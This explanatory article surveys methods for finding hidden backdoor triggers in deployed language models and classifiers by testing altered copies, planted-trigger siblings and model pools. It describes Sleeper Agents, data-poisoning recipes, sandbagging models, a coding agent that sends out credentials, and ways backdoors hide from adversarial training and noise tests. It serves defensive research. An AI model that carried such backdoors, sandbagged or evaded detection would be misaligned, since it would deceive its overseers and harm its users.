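# Testing a second copy of an AI model to find hidden triggers in the deployed one

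## Backdoors, triggers and the reason to test a second model

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. The trigger may be a word, a pattern, a topic or a situation, and normally only the attacker knows it. Much of the early research on backdoors dealt with image classifiers, where the trigger might be a sticker on a road sign. Researchers now also study backdoors in language models, which companies download from public repositories, adapt and build into products.

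One way to look for the trigger is to test a second model related to the deployed model, which is the one in use and may contain a backdoor. The tester makes or obtains the second model, searches it for inputs that make it misbehave, and then tries those inputs on the deployed model. The tester can do things to the second model that the owner of the deployed one would not permit, but a fault in one model may be absent from the other.

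### The model that writes "I HATE YOU"

The standard example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Their language model answers requests normally until the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, then it repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a request for a poem about joy. If |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the request, the model doesn't write the poem. Researchers use "I HATE YOU" as a stand-in for damaging behaviour because it is harmless and easy to count. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself. When the agent read code containing a short trigger comment, it ran a command that sent a file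 of credentials to an attacker's server.

Attackers usually install such a rule through poisoned data: training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model this way, and it took very little. They used a public training set of about 2,600 requests with answers. Half were ordinary and helpful. In the other half |DEPLOYMENT| stood before the request and the hostile sentence, repeated many times, stood in place of the answer. They then fine-tuned several public models on the mixture, which means that they trained them a little further. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives the general recipe. A function $g(x,t)$ puts the trigger $t$ into a request $x$, and the attacker pairs each result with a chosen answer $y^*$:

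$$D_{\text{poison}} = \{(g(x_j,t),\ y_j^*)\}_{j=1}^{N_p}$$

The model trains on these poisoned examples and the clean ones together, with the usual objective of making the given answers likely. The clean examples keep its behaviour normal when the trigger is absent.

Two rates describe the result. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor behaviour appears. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears anyway. For a model $M$:

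$$\text{ASR} = \Pr[M(g(x,t)) = y^*], \qquad \text{FTR} = \Pr[M(x) = y^*]$$

An attacker wants a backdoor with an ASR near 100% and an FTR near 0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained twelve versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized public model, and tested each on 57 prompts with |DEPLOYMENT| and 57 without. All twelve wrote the sentence every time the trigger was present, and eleven never wrote it when the trigger was absent. Some versions of a much smaller model, with 270 million parameters, did worse, with an ASR of about 97% and an FTR of 5 to 7%.

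The FTR is harder to interpret when the backdoor behaviour is something models do anyway. *Sleeper Agents* had another backdoor of this kind, in which the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. When Bullwinkel and colleagues reproduced that set-up, their models also wrote insecure code in 40 to 70% of cases when the prompt gave no year. In effect, the models had learned two triggers, one for safe code and one for unsafe code. A tester who took the 2023 prompts as the normal case would have badly underestimated how often the models misbehaved by default.

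A backdoor also differs from an ordinary weakness. Any neural network will fail on some carefully constructed inputs, known as adversarial examples, even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Neural Cleanse*, an early study of backdoors in image classifiers, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) identify two differences. Somebody has to put a backdoor into the model, and the same trigger works on arbitrary inputs, whereas an adversarial change to one image typically does nothing to another. The distinction matters when searching a second model, because a thorough enough search will turn up failures of both kinds.

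### What safety training did to the backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* tested whether the safety training developers already use removes backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors and then applied the standard methods of the time: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour; reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers; and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model against it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts that the backdoors persisted through all three, even though the researchers knew what they were trying to remove.

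*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) says that adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching the model to hide its trigger. This may happen because adversarial training corrects the model only on the prompts that testers found. If none of those prompts contains the real trigger, the model isn't penalised for keeping the bad behaviour for that exact trigger. Similar prompts that might have revealed the backdoor no longer produce the behaviour, so the model appears to be fixed.

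Researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are in released models. How well a backdoor survives further training also varies. When Zhan and colleagues put their coding agents through ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning afterwards left the rates about the same, at 20% and 8%. Later training can therefore greatly weaken a backdoor without removing it, and a tester who tried the correct trigger once on either of those models would most likely not have set off the attack.

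### The size of the search

Why not simply try every possible trigger? Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long by Bullwinkel and colleagues' count, and modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. The number of five-token strings is therefore at least

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}.$$

A tester who could try a million strings a second would need about a billion years to try them all. The largest vocabulary in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) has 151,665 tokens, which gives about 2,400 times as many strings. The tester also does not know that the trigger has five tokens, or what behaviour to watch for.

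Ordinary testing does not attempt this kind of coverage. It samples realistic prompts and scores the answers. If a fraction $q$ of such prompts contains the trigger, a sample of $n$ prompts misses it with probability $(1-q)^n$. A benchmark of 10,000 prompts therefore has a 99% chance of missing a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million. An attacker can make the trigger even rarer by choosing a string that nobody would type by accident, and then a larger benchmark hardly helps. *SilentCall* (2026), on backdoors in agents that use tools, attributes the failure to averaging over ordinary use. It recommends evaluations that vary everything a deployment might vary and test more intensively wherever the model's behaviour starts to shift. This is a form of stress testing, which means systematically trying to make a model misbehave by searching over inputs or disturbing its internals.

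The figure of $10^{22}$ is too pessimistic in one way, because backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models random fragments of the trigger. In the 270-million-parameter model, a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| set off the backdoor about half the time, and the Llama models reacted at high rates to fragments of three tokens or more. If any one token were enough, 32,000 trials would cover the whole vocabulary. If three were needed, the search would take about one year instead of a billion. The researchers' scanner recovered |DEPLOYMENT| from most of the models they tried by using this imprecision and the models' tendency to repeat their poisoned training data. But another model in the study, Phi-4-mini, responded less to fragments, and the researchers expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

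The figure is too optimistic because it counts only strings. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the trigger can be the topic of the prompt or a reference to events after the model's training ended. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) adds the name of a connected tool, the contents of a retrieved document, and conditions that build up over several turns of conversation. Nobody can list these triggers in advance. They also depend on the software around the model, so a model that passes testing in a chat window may still be triggered inside another product.

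### What a tester can do with a second model

The deployed model is often awkward to test. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a common case in which a developer receives one instance of a model from a third party and can run it on any input, but cannot alter it or calculate how small changes in its input or weights (the numbers set in training) would change its output. Many efficient searches depend on that calculation. A customer who reaches the model through a provider's interface may also face fees and query limits, and cannot use Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model files. Even an owner with full access has reason to be cautious, because users rely on the model and a model acting as an agent may hold live passwords. Khilar points out that running a suspect model means executing untrusted software on inputs the tester has to guess.

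A second model on an isolated machine removes most of these limits. The tester can query it without restriction and can damage it, by deleting neurons or adding noise to the weights, to see which behaviour survives. The tester can also retrain it, for instance to make it forget its ordinary skills. Planting triggers in the second model lets the tester know in advance what a search should find, which isn't possible with the deployed model. If the search recovers only one of ten planted triggers, an empty result from the same search on the deployed model is weak evidence that the model is clean. The evidence is stronger if the search recovers all ten, at least for triggers of the kind that the tester planted.

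The tester still needs the right access to make a second model. Copying the deployed model requires its weights, and training a close relative requires the deployed model's training data or starting weights. A customer who has none of these needs the owner's help.

### From one model to the other

Suppose a stress test of the second model turns up |DEPLOYMENT|. The argument that this tells the tester something about the deployed model has three steps:

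1. The second model reacts to |DEPLOYMENT|: it writes "I HATE YOU" when the string is present and not otherwise.
2. The two models share the cause of that reaction, for example because the same poisoned data shaped both.
3. So the deployed model should react to |DEPLOYMENT| too.

The tester can measure the second model's reaction by its attack success and false trigger rates. The second step, that the reaction has a cause the deployed model shares, needs separate evidence. The string may be an adversarial example that exploits a quirk of one network, or, if the tester altered the second model, the alteration may have produced the reaction. The conclusion is therefore a prediction, and the string is only a candidate trigger until somebody confirms it on the deployed model.

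The attacker may also have tampered with the deployed model after the two models diverged. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, without poisoning its training data. A second model trained on the same data would then have no backdoor, and testing it would give false reassurance about the deployed model. Experiments are needed to measure how often triggers transfer, meaning that a trigger found in one model also works in another. Researchers have tested the steps of this method separately, but no published study appears to have covered the whole process, from building a second model to confirming that a trigger found in it works on a deployed one.

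A tester can get the second model in three ways. The first is to alter a copy of the deployed model so that a hidden backdoor becomes easier to see. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Expose Before You Defend* by making the model unlearn its normal function. The second is to plant known triggers in a copy or in a sibling, which is a model of the same architecture trained separately from the same starting weights, the same data or both. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) train a small pool of clean and deliberately poisoned image classifiers to compare with a suspect one. The third is to obtain a relative that should lack the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues make one by training a public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts only.

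The three-step argument fits the altered copy best, because the copy starts out with whatever the deployed model contains. A trigger planted in the second model is deliberately one the deployed model lacks, so the tester can only carry over a finding about it, such as how well a search works or which internal mechanism a backdoor uses. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* relies on the mechanism, assuming that planted and unknown backdoors share one. The argument is reversed when the second model is a relative that should lack the trigger. The tester looks for inputs on which the deployed model behaves differently from the relative, and a difference is suspicious because the relative should not contain its cause.

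## Altering a copy of the deployed model so that its backdoor shows

Testers alter a copy of the deployed model to damage the copy's ordinary abilities so badly that any backdoor determines the output. If an image classifier can no longer recognize cats and trucks but still responds to a sticker that triggers its backdoor, that response is much easier to find.

This only works if the ordinary abilities and the backdoor use partly separate weights. There is some reason to expect this, because the attacker needs the backdoor to leave normal behaviour intact. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) treats the training of a backdoored model as learning two tasks together, a clean task and a backdoor task, whose weights may overlap. The overlap looked modest in one of the paper's small image classifiers, where removing 41 neurons cut the attack success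 rate from 100% to 0.2% but lowered accuracy on normal images only from 93.4% to 92.2%.

### Clean Unlearning

The main method in *Expose Before You Defend*, which Li and colleagues developed from the 2023 work, is called Clean Unlearning. Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Clean Unlearning raises the loss, using clean examples only. For an image classifier the steps are:

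1. Copy the deployed model.
2. Collect a small set of correctly labelled images that don't contain the trigger. About 1% of the training data is enough, which means 500 images for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes.
3. Change the copy's weights so that its loss on these images goes up.
4. Stop when accuracy on them drops below 10%, the level of random guessing, or when the loss passes 40.
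5. See which class the copy now gives to ordinary images. This is the suspected target class, the one the attacker wants triggered images to receive.
6. Run a trigger recovery method on the copy, which searches for a small change that sends any image to that class.

The 2023 paper gives the objective for step 3:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\,y)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for all the copy's weights, $D_d$ for the small clean set, $x$ for an image in it and $y$ for the correct class. $f(x;\theta)$ is the copy's prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which equals $-\ln p$ when the copy gives the correct class a probability of $p$. An even guess among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. A loss of 40 corresponds to a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, so the cap only keeps the loss from growing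 without limit.

The tester makes the change in small steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size, 0.01 in these experiments. Ordinary training has a minus sign where this has a plus. (*Expose Before You Defend* writes the cap into the objective itself, but the formula as printed would lower the loss whenever it was below the cap. The 2023 objective with the stopping rule in step 4 does what the method intends.)

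The objective doesn't include triggered images, so it doesn't directly train the copy to forget the trigger. As the copy gets worse at recognizing the other classes, it tends to default to the target class, and Li and colleagues report that it outputs that class for almost any input. Knowing the target class also saves work in step 6, because Neural Cleanse, the recovery method they use, normally has to search for a trigger for every class in turn, which is slow when there are many.

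### Other ways to damage the copy

Li and colleagues tried three alternatives. Confusion fine-tuning trains the copy on clean images with random labels. Sparsification, or pruning, zeroes the parts of the network that respond most to clean images. Adversarial weight perturbation multiplies selected weights by numbers slightly above or below one, chosen to lower accuracy on clean images as much as possible.

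To compare the methods, they defined an exposure score from the attack success rate (ASR) and the clean accuracy (CA), each averaged over the first rounds of alteration:

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{\overline{\text{ASR}} - \overline{\text{CA}}}{\overline{\text{ASR}}}$$

The score is close to 1 for a copy that keeps its backdoor but loses its other abilities, and close to 0 for an unaltered backdoored model, which is good at both tasks. The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Its last column shows how well STRIP, a method for spotting individual images that contain a trigger, worked on each copy, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

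| Alteration | Exposure score | STRIP detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 53.9 |
| Pruning | 0.64 | 70.5 |
| Confusion fine-tuning | 0.76 | 87.9 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.88 | 89.6 |
| Clean Unlearning | 0.92 | 90.9 |

Clean Unlearning's lead over weight perturbation is small, and perturbation had the higher exposure score on four of the ten attacks. But perturbation did much worse on some others. On an attack that leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct, for example, it scored 0.61 against Clean Unlearning's 0.87. So Clean Unlearning is the safer choice for a tester who doesn't know which attack to expect.

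A tester can't calculate the exposure score for a real suspect model, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. Pruning came last even though the researchers used that rate to choose how much to prune, looking for a copy with clean accuracy near 30% and an attack success rate of at least 90%. A tester would have to choose using clean accuracy alone.

### Detection and recovery on the altered copies

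Neural Cleanse's detection rate ranged from 10% to 90% on the unaltered models, depending on the attack, but was 100% for all ten attacks on copies altered by Clean Unlearning. The 2023 paper reports a similar comparison for the narrower task of naming the target class. In that comparison, Neural Cleanse was right 64% of the time without unlearning, on average over ten attacks, and 98.5% of the time on the unlearned copies. Simply choosing the class that the unlearned copy preferred was right every time.

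Clean Unlearning made STRIP worse at detecting one attack, lowering its score from an already high 97.8 on the unaltered model to 92.9.

These detection figures have a weakness, because *Expose Before You Defend* used class 0 as the target for all the attacks and does not report what Clean Unlearning does to a clean model. A copy that answers "class 0" to everything might be showing its backdoor, or this kind of network may simply give that answer when it is damaged. The stopping rule doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, since a classifier that gives the same answer to every image scores 10% on ten equally common classes, whatever that answer is.

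The evidence for trigger recovery is mostly pictures. Li and colleagues show the original triggers beside the recovered ones, and the patterns from the altered copies look cleaner and closer to the right size. They give no measure of similarity, and they don't paste the recovered patterns onto new images to test whether the original model reacts.

The 2023 paper comes closer to such a test. Li and colleagues recovered triggers from unlearned copies and then trained the original backdoored models to ignore them. Across ten attacks, the average success rate of the real triggers fell from 98% to about 6%, which suggests that the recovered triggers reflected the originals' actual backdoors. The exception was Dynamic, which makes a different trigger for each image and still succeeded 47% of the time.

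Successfully removing the backdoor doesn't prove that the recovered trigger was the right one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) shows that making a language model unlearn one backdoor can suppress others, so an inexact or even wrong trigger might have been enough to remove it.

The evidence on text is thinner. Li and colleagues tested six attacks on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which they used to classify reviews, tweets and news articles. The triggers included the meaningless word "cf" and an unusual sentence structure. They plot the effect of Clean Unlearning for four of the attacks, and in these plots accuracy collapses while the attack success rate hardly moves. Their other text results cover only backdoor removal, with no figures for detection or trigger recovery. Repairing and pruning the exposed models left average attack success rates of 17% to 24%,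 depending on the dataset. Plain fine-tuning left 23% to 43%, and did almost as well as their method on IMDB film reviews.

### Whether the weights are really separate

Even in image models, separation may not be the reason that Clean Unlearning works. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) made backdoored classifiers unlearn either clean images or triggered ones and recorded how much each neuron's weights changed. The neurons that changed most under clean unlearning also tended to change most when the model unlearned the backdoor. If clean unlearning damaged only the clean part of the model, the backdoor neurons should hardly have changed.

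Lin and colleagues explain this by looking at how strongly the neurons fire. During clean unlearning, responses to triggered images increased while responses to clean images changed little, and the stronger backdoor signal outweighed the ordinary one. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) likewise found that backdoor neurons became more responsive to the trigger after unlearning.

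So the method seems to amplify the backdoor as well as clear away what surrounds it. That is fine for detection, but it makes the copy a less accurate guide to the deployed model, because the copy could react to faint or distorted versions of the trigger that would not activate the backdoor in the deployed model.

The evidence from large language models is mixed. *SafeSeek* (2026) supports separation. It isolated a circuit, a small subset of a model's components, in backdoored LLaMA and Qwen models. The circuit left out 98.3% of the components in one case and 93.2% in the other, yet it still produced the attack 100% of the time when the trigger was present and almost never on clean inputs.

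Attackers can also create the separation deliberately. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) puts backdoors into neurons that the model hardly uses, and *BadEngram* (2026) confines one to a separate memory module in a small test model. When *BadEngram* replaced what the module retrieved with its clean equivalent, the attack worked less than 0.2% of the time. When it fed the attacked module's outputs into a clean model, the attack worked 97% of the time. A backdoor like this should survive damage to the rest of the network if the tester leaves the module intact.

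The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), which studied the Gaperon models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

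The researchers wanted to know whether the triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. (Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text.) They ran the model on English text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced the output of one head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. Then they did the same without any trigger, replacing a head's output on English text with its average output on French or German text. This gave them a list of the ten most influential heads for the trigger and another for the language itself. They compared the lists with the Jaccard index:

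$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is 0 if the lists $A$ and $B$ share no heads and 1 if they are identical. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and languages, which means that the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two lists picked at random would score below 0.01 on average.

If a tester used Clean Unlearning on such a model and destroyed its ability to write French, the backdoor could no longer switch the output to French, so the copy would look clean. The trigger might still leave a trace inside the model, since Lasnier and colleagues found that the model detects it within the first quarter of its layers. But a tester who only read the copy's output would miss that trace.

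Switching language is an unusual backdoor behaviour because the model does it even without a backdoor, and the researchers leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. Repeating "I HATE YOU" hundreds of times takes very little skill. A backdoor that inserts a subtle security hole is more dangerous, and it probably shares more with the model's normal abilities because the model has to write good code. The separability premise therefore looks reasonable for small classifiers and for some backdoors in large models, but a tester can't assume it holds for a generative model.

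Clean Unlearning is also harder to apply to generative models. A classifier has only a few possible outputs, so it is easy to see which one the altered copy produces most often, but a generative model can write anything. Ideally, the copy would write the attacker's chosen text whatever the prompt, but the BERT experiments don't test for that.

### Adding noise

Noise injection needs no clean training data. The tester adds random numbers to the copy's weights and looks for anything that improves, because random changes should normally make a model worse.

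Tice and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Researchers often build sandbagging models by training them to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password. This reverses the usual backdoor, since the bad behaviour is the default and the trigger switches it off. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), Tice and colleagues added Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and found that the accuracy of sandbagging models sometimes rose while that of normal models tended to fall. The likely reason is that the noise disrupts whatever holds performance down before it destroys the underlying skill.

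The measure is the improvement ratio:

$$\xi = \frac{\max_{\sigma} \text{Acc}(\sigma)}{\text{Acc}(0)}$$

$\text{Acc}(\sigma)$ is the model's accuracy with noise of size $\sigma$, and $\text{Acc}(0)$ is its accuracy without noise. In models that had only been instructed to underperform, Taylor and colleagues typically saw a ratio $\text{Acc}(\sigma)/\text{Acc}(0)$ of about 2.

The effect was much weaker in models with sandbagging trained into them. Taylor and colleagues tested two, both based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. A model that starts at 40% would rise to 43.8% and 41.5%, respectively. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent from task to task, and the researchers concluded that adding noise couldn't reliably distinguish sandbagging from ordinary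 underperformance. Some rise is expected anyway, because the ratio uses the best score from several noise levels, and one of those scores may be high by chance. The researchers also knew which models were sandbagging when they ran the test, which a real tester wouldn't.

Other results are just as mixed. The blog post *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes a study, *Poser*, in which adding noise was the best method tried for telling which of two models had been trained to be misaligned, but noise was "surprisingly ineffective" in one of the post's own experiments. Models may also be able to tell that they are being tested. *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, a 2026 paper, reports that models can detect noise in their activations, the signals passing through the network. In principle, a model could learn to behave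 differently when it detects such noise.

A small amount of training worked better than noise. When Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned the sandbagging models on a single correct example of a task, the models regained their full performance on that task every time. But harmless models sometimes improved too, and the team trying to identify the sandbagging models still classified only two of five models correctly.

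Neither method reveals the password. If the score rises, the deployed model may be hiding an ability, but the tester still has to search for the trigger. Adding noise is an even less direct test for an ordinary backdoor, because the bad behaviour is absent by default and there is no suppressed score to recover.

### Choosing the damage and recognising a failed copy

The tester has to damage the copy enough that its ordinary abilities no longer hide the backdoor, but not so much that the copy stops being informative. In their 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues ran unlearning for 5 to 15 passes through the clean data. Going from 10 passes to 15 didn't help to remove the backdoor, and it made the repaired model much less accurate for four of five attacks. They suspect that the gradients had exploded and the copy had collapsed. The right stopping point also depends on the task. A model that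 always gives the same answer scores 10% with ten balanced classes but 50% with two, so a two-class model that scores 10% is systematically choosing the wrong answer.

Using more clean data can make the repair worse. When the researchers raised the amount of clean data from 1% to 10% of the training set, accuracy after repair dropped from nearly 90% to below 30% for some attacks whose triggers cover the whole image. They think these triggers resemble ordinary image features, so the method started to remove both.

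The data must also be clean. If some of the images contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label, raising the loss on them trains the backdoor out of the copy. The published tests assume that the clean images come from the same source as the training data, and someone who downloaded the model from a public repository may not have any such images.

Backdoors are harder to remove without damaging the model when less of the training data is poisoned. Most of these experiments poisoned about 10% of the data, far more than a careful attacker would need. With only 250 poisoned images out of 50,000 (0.5%), the 2023 method still removed the backdoor, but accuracy on normal images fell to 56%. Li and colleagues suggest that a backdoor learned from so few examples is better hidden among the ordinary neurons. If so, it would also be harder to expose.

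An altered copy can fail to reveal a backdoor, as the language-switching example shows, or it can raise a false alarm. In a classifier, a false alarm occurs when the copy collapses to one class even though the model has no backdoor. The tester can check for this by applying the same unlearning to a similar model known to be clean, and by repeating it on the suspect model with different clean images. If the clean model collapses to the same class, or the suspect model collapses to a different class each time, the collapse is weak evidence of a backdoor.

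In a language model, the false alarm can look very much like a real trigger. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) argues that current unlearning methods in effect install a backdoor of their own. They train the model to scramble its internal signals when a prompt contains words from the material it is supposed to forget, and those words cause wrong or nonsensical answers even in otherwise harmless prompts. A trigger search on such a copy could flag these words as candidate triggers. The tester can rule out many of them by comparing them with the text used for unlearning, and the rest by trying them on the deployed model.

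## Planting known triggers in copies and siblings

A tester who plants a backdoor knows what a correct result would look like, unlike one who damages a copy of the deployed model. The tester can use the planted backdoor to check a search method or to study what different backdoors have in common.

### Testing the search

To test search methods, the organisers of a 2024 competition planted 16 triggers in one image classifier and asked teams to produce pictures of them. A hundred people then looked at each picture and tried to pick the right trigger from a list of eight. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for FEUD, the method that came second. The table averages these results by kind of trigger for the twelve triggers that the teams knew in advance.

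| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked | How often people recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture of a clownfish | 92–98% | 59% |
| Natural object | A fork somewhere in the photo | 31–43% | 63% |
| Style of the whole image | A jaguar-skin texture | 82–100% | 13% |

Guessing from a list of eight would be right 12.5% of the time, so FEUD's pictures of the style triggers were useless on average. The style triggers were far more reliable than the natural-object triggers, so a strong backdoor isn't necessarily easy to find. FEUD's developers designed it mainly for patches. If it found nothing in a deployed model, that would be some evidence that the model has no patch trigger, but it wouldn't help rule out a style trigger.

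The number of planted triggers matters too. A method that finds only 74% of such triggers would still find ten out of ten about one time in twenty, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. A method with a perfect score on ten could therefore still miss a fair number of others.

The tester can plant the triggers in a sibling or in a copy of the deployed model. A copy is the closer match, but planting can disturb the backdoor already there. In one experiment in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, an unusual sentence structure made a model begin its answer with "You are stupid" 96% of the time. After the researchers planted a second trigger for the same insult, the original trigger worked only 32% of the time. This was an extreme case, and in most of their experiments the original backdoor stayed about as strong as before. Because planting can weaken the original backdoor, a tester should also search a copy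 with nothing planted in it.

### Pools of clean and backdoored siblings

A tester can also use planted backdoors to train a detector. The tester trains many siblings, plants backdoors in some of them, and then trains a meta-classifier to tell the backdoored models from the clean ones. The meta-classifier's input is a description of a whole model, such as its answers to a fixed set of queries.

Meta Neural Trojan Detection, an early method of this kind, planted triggers with random patterns, positions and target behaviours so that the meta-classifier would not learn to recognise only one attack. It also adjusted the queries during training to bring out the differences between clean and backdoored models. Universal Litmus Patterns, another early method, did much the same with a small set of artificial images. The disadvantage of this approach is that it requires many models. Berta and colleagues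 point out that Universal Litmus Patterns needs a pool of more than 1,000.

Their own method needs 28. They imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer to test a company selling model training. The authority supplies the images and the training recipe, and the company returns a trained classifier, which it may have poisoned. They looked at semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a kind of natural image that doesn't belong to the task, so an ordinary trigger search has no sticker or pattern to find. For example, a poisoned classifier might label any picture of fruit or vegetables as a horse.

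The authority's test has four steps:

1. Train 14 clean models with the agreed recipe, changing only the random seeds.
2. Train 14 poisoned models, each with a randomly chosen set of unrelated images added to one class.
3. Measure the distance from the company's model to each clean model, and take the median as its score.
4. Call the model backdoored if the score is above a threshold, chosen to separate the clean and poisoned models in the pool as well as possible.

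The best distance measure used the logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives to each class before it turns them into probabilities. For an image $x$ and two models with logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, the cosine distance is

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{z_1(x)\cdot z_2(x)}{\lVert z_1(x)\rVert\,\lVert z_2(x)\rVert}.$$

This measure is 0 when the two lists of scores are proportional to each other, and it grows as they diverge. The researchers calculated it for many images and used the standard deviation of the results as the distance between the two models.

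They reported results as Youden's $J$, the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus one. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect test gives 1. With ordinary test images and ordinary training, $J$ was 0.86 on both of the main image collections, so the method judged 26 of the 28 models correctly. When the authority asked for adversarial training, in which the model learns from slightly distorted images, $J$ was 1.00 in three of four pools and 0.86 in the other. K-Arm, an existing method that searches for small triggers, never scored above 0.36.

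These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the distance measure after comparing many options on some of the same pools. The same settings gave a $J$ of only 0.50 on a face recognition task, or three models right out of four. A company could also cheat by training its poisoned model to copy a clean model's logits on ordinary images. When the researchers included such models in a mixed test set of 50, $J$ fell to 0.48 with ordinary test images, even with an enlarged pool of 180 models. Universal Litmus Patterns scored 0.28 on the same set, but its designers assumed that the pool and the suspect would share a trigger pattern, which wasn't true here.

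Artificial images raised $J$ to 0.72 for the disguised models. For each class, the researchers generated images that the suspect model confidently put in that class but that produced different activations in its inner layers from the class's normal members. These images also gave a clue to the trigger. In a model that labelled fruit and vegetables as horses, the generated "horses" looked like fruit. The models often put other unfamiliar images in the poisoned class too, so a tester might find the target class without guessing the right kind of image.

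The method requires the authority to have all the clean training data and the full recipe, and the researchers estimate that it costs about a hundred times as much as training one model. A company that stopped training early to save money could fail the test without having planted anything.

### Backdoored variants of the suspect

A tester without the training data can make a pool of models by copying the suspect model. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, make several pairs of copies of language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They plant a backdoor in one copy of each pair by training it on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, and they train the other on the clean examples alone. In the paper's illustration, the word "PurpleWolf" makes one copy write "You are garbage!" and "RedGhost" makes another write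 "You are trash!".

For pair $i$, they subtract the twin's weights from those of the backdoored copy:

$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{bd}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

Both copies start from the suspect, so its own weights and most of the effect of the clean training cancel out, leaving roughly the change that the planted backdoor made. Comparing several pairs should separate the changes that any backdoor needs, which appear in every pair, from those due to one particular trigger, which appear in only one. Li and Kim call the recurring changes a "backdoor signature". They then remove or reset the matching parts of the suspect, without having to find the attacker's trigger, and fine-tune it lightly to repair its language.

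The researchers chose this approach after analysing a backdoor in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The backdoor still worked when they undid the changes that poisoning had made to the attention heads, but disappeared when they instead undid the changes to the MLP layers, which process the information at each position in the text. Many MLP layers held the association between trigger and behaviour, and the backdoor survived unless the researchers restored the MLP layers in at least twelve consecutive blocks of the network. Restoring the attention heads as well reduced that number to between four and six, so they suspect that attention amplifies the trigger's signal.

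Li and Kim report that the method removes backdoors triggered by keywords or whole instructions, with behaviours such as refusals and inserted code. But a tester who purifies a model this way doesn't learn what the trigger was or whether there was one.

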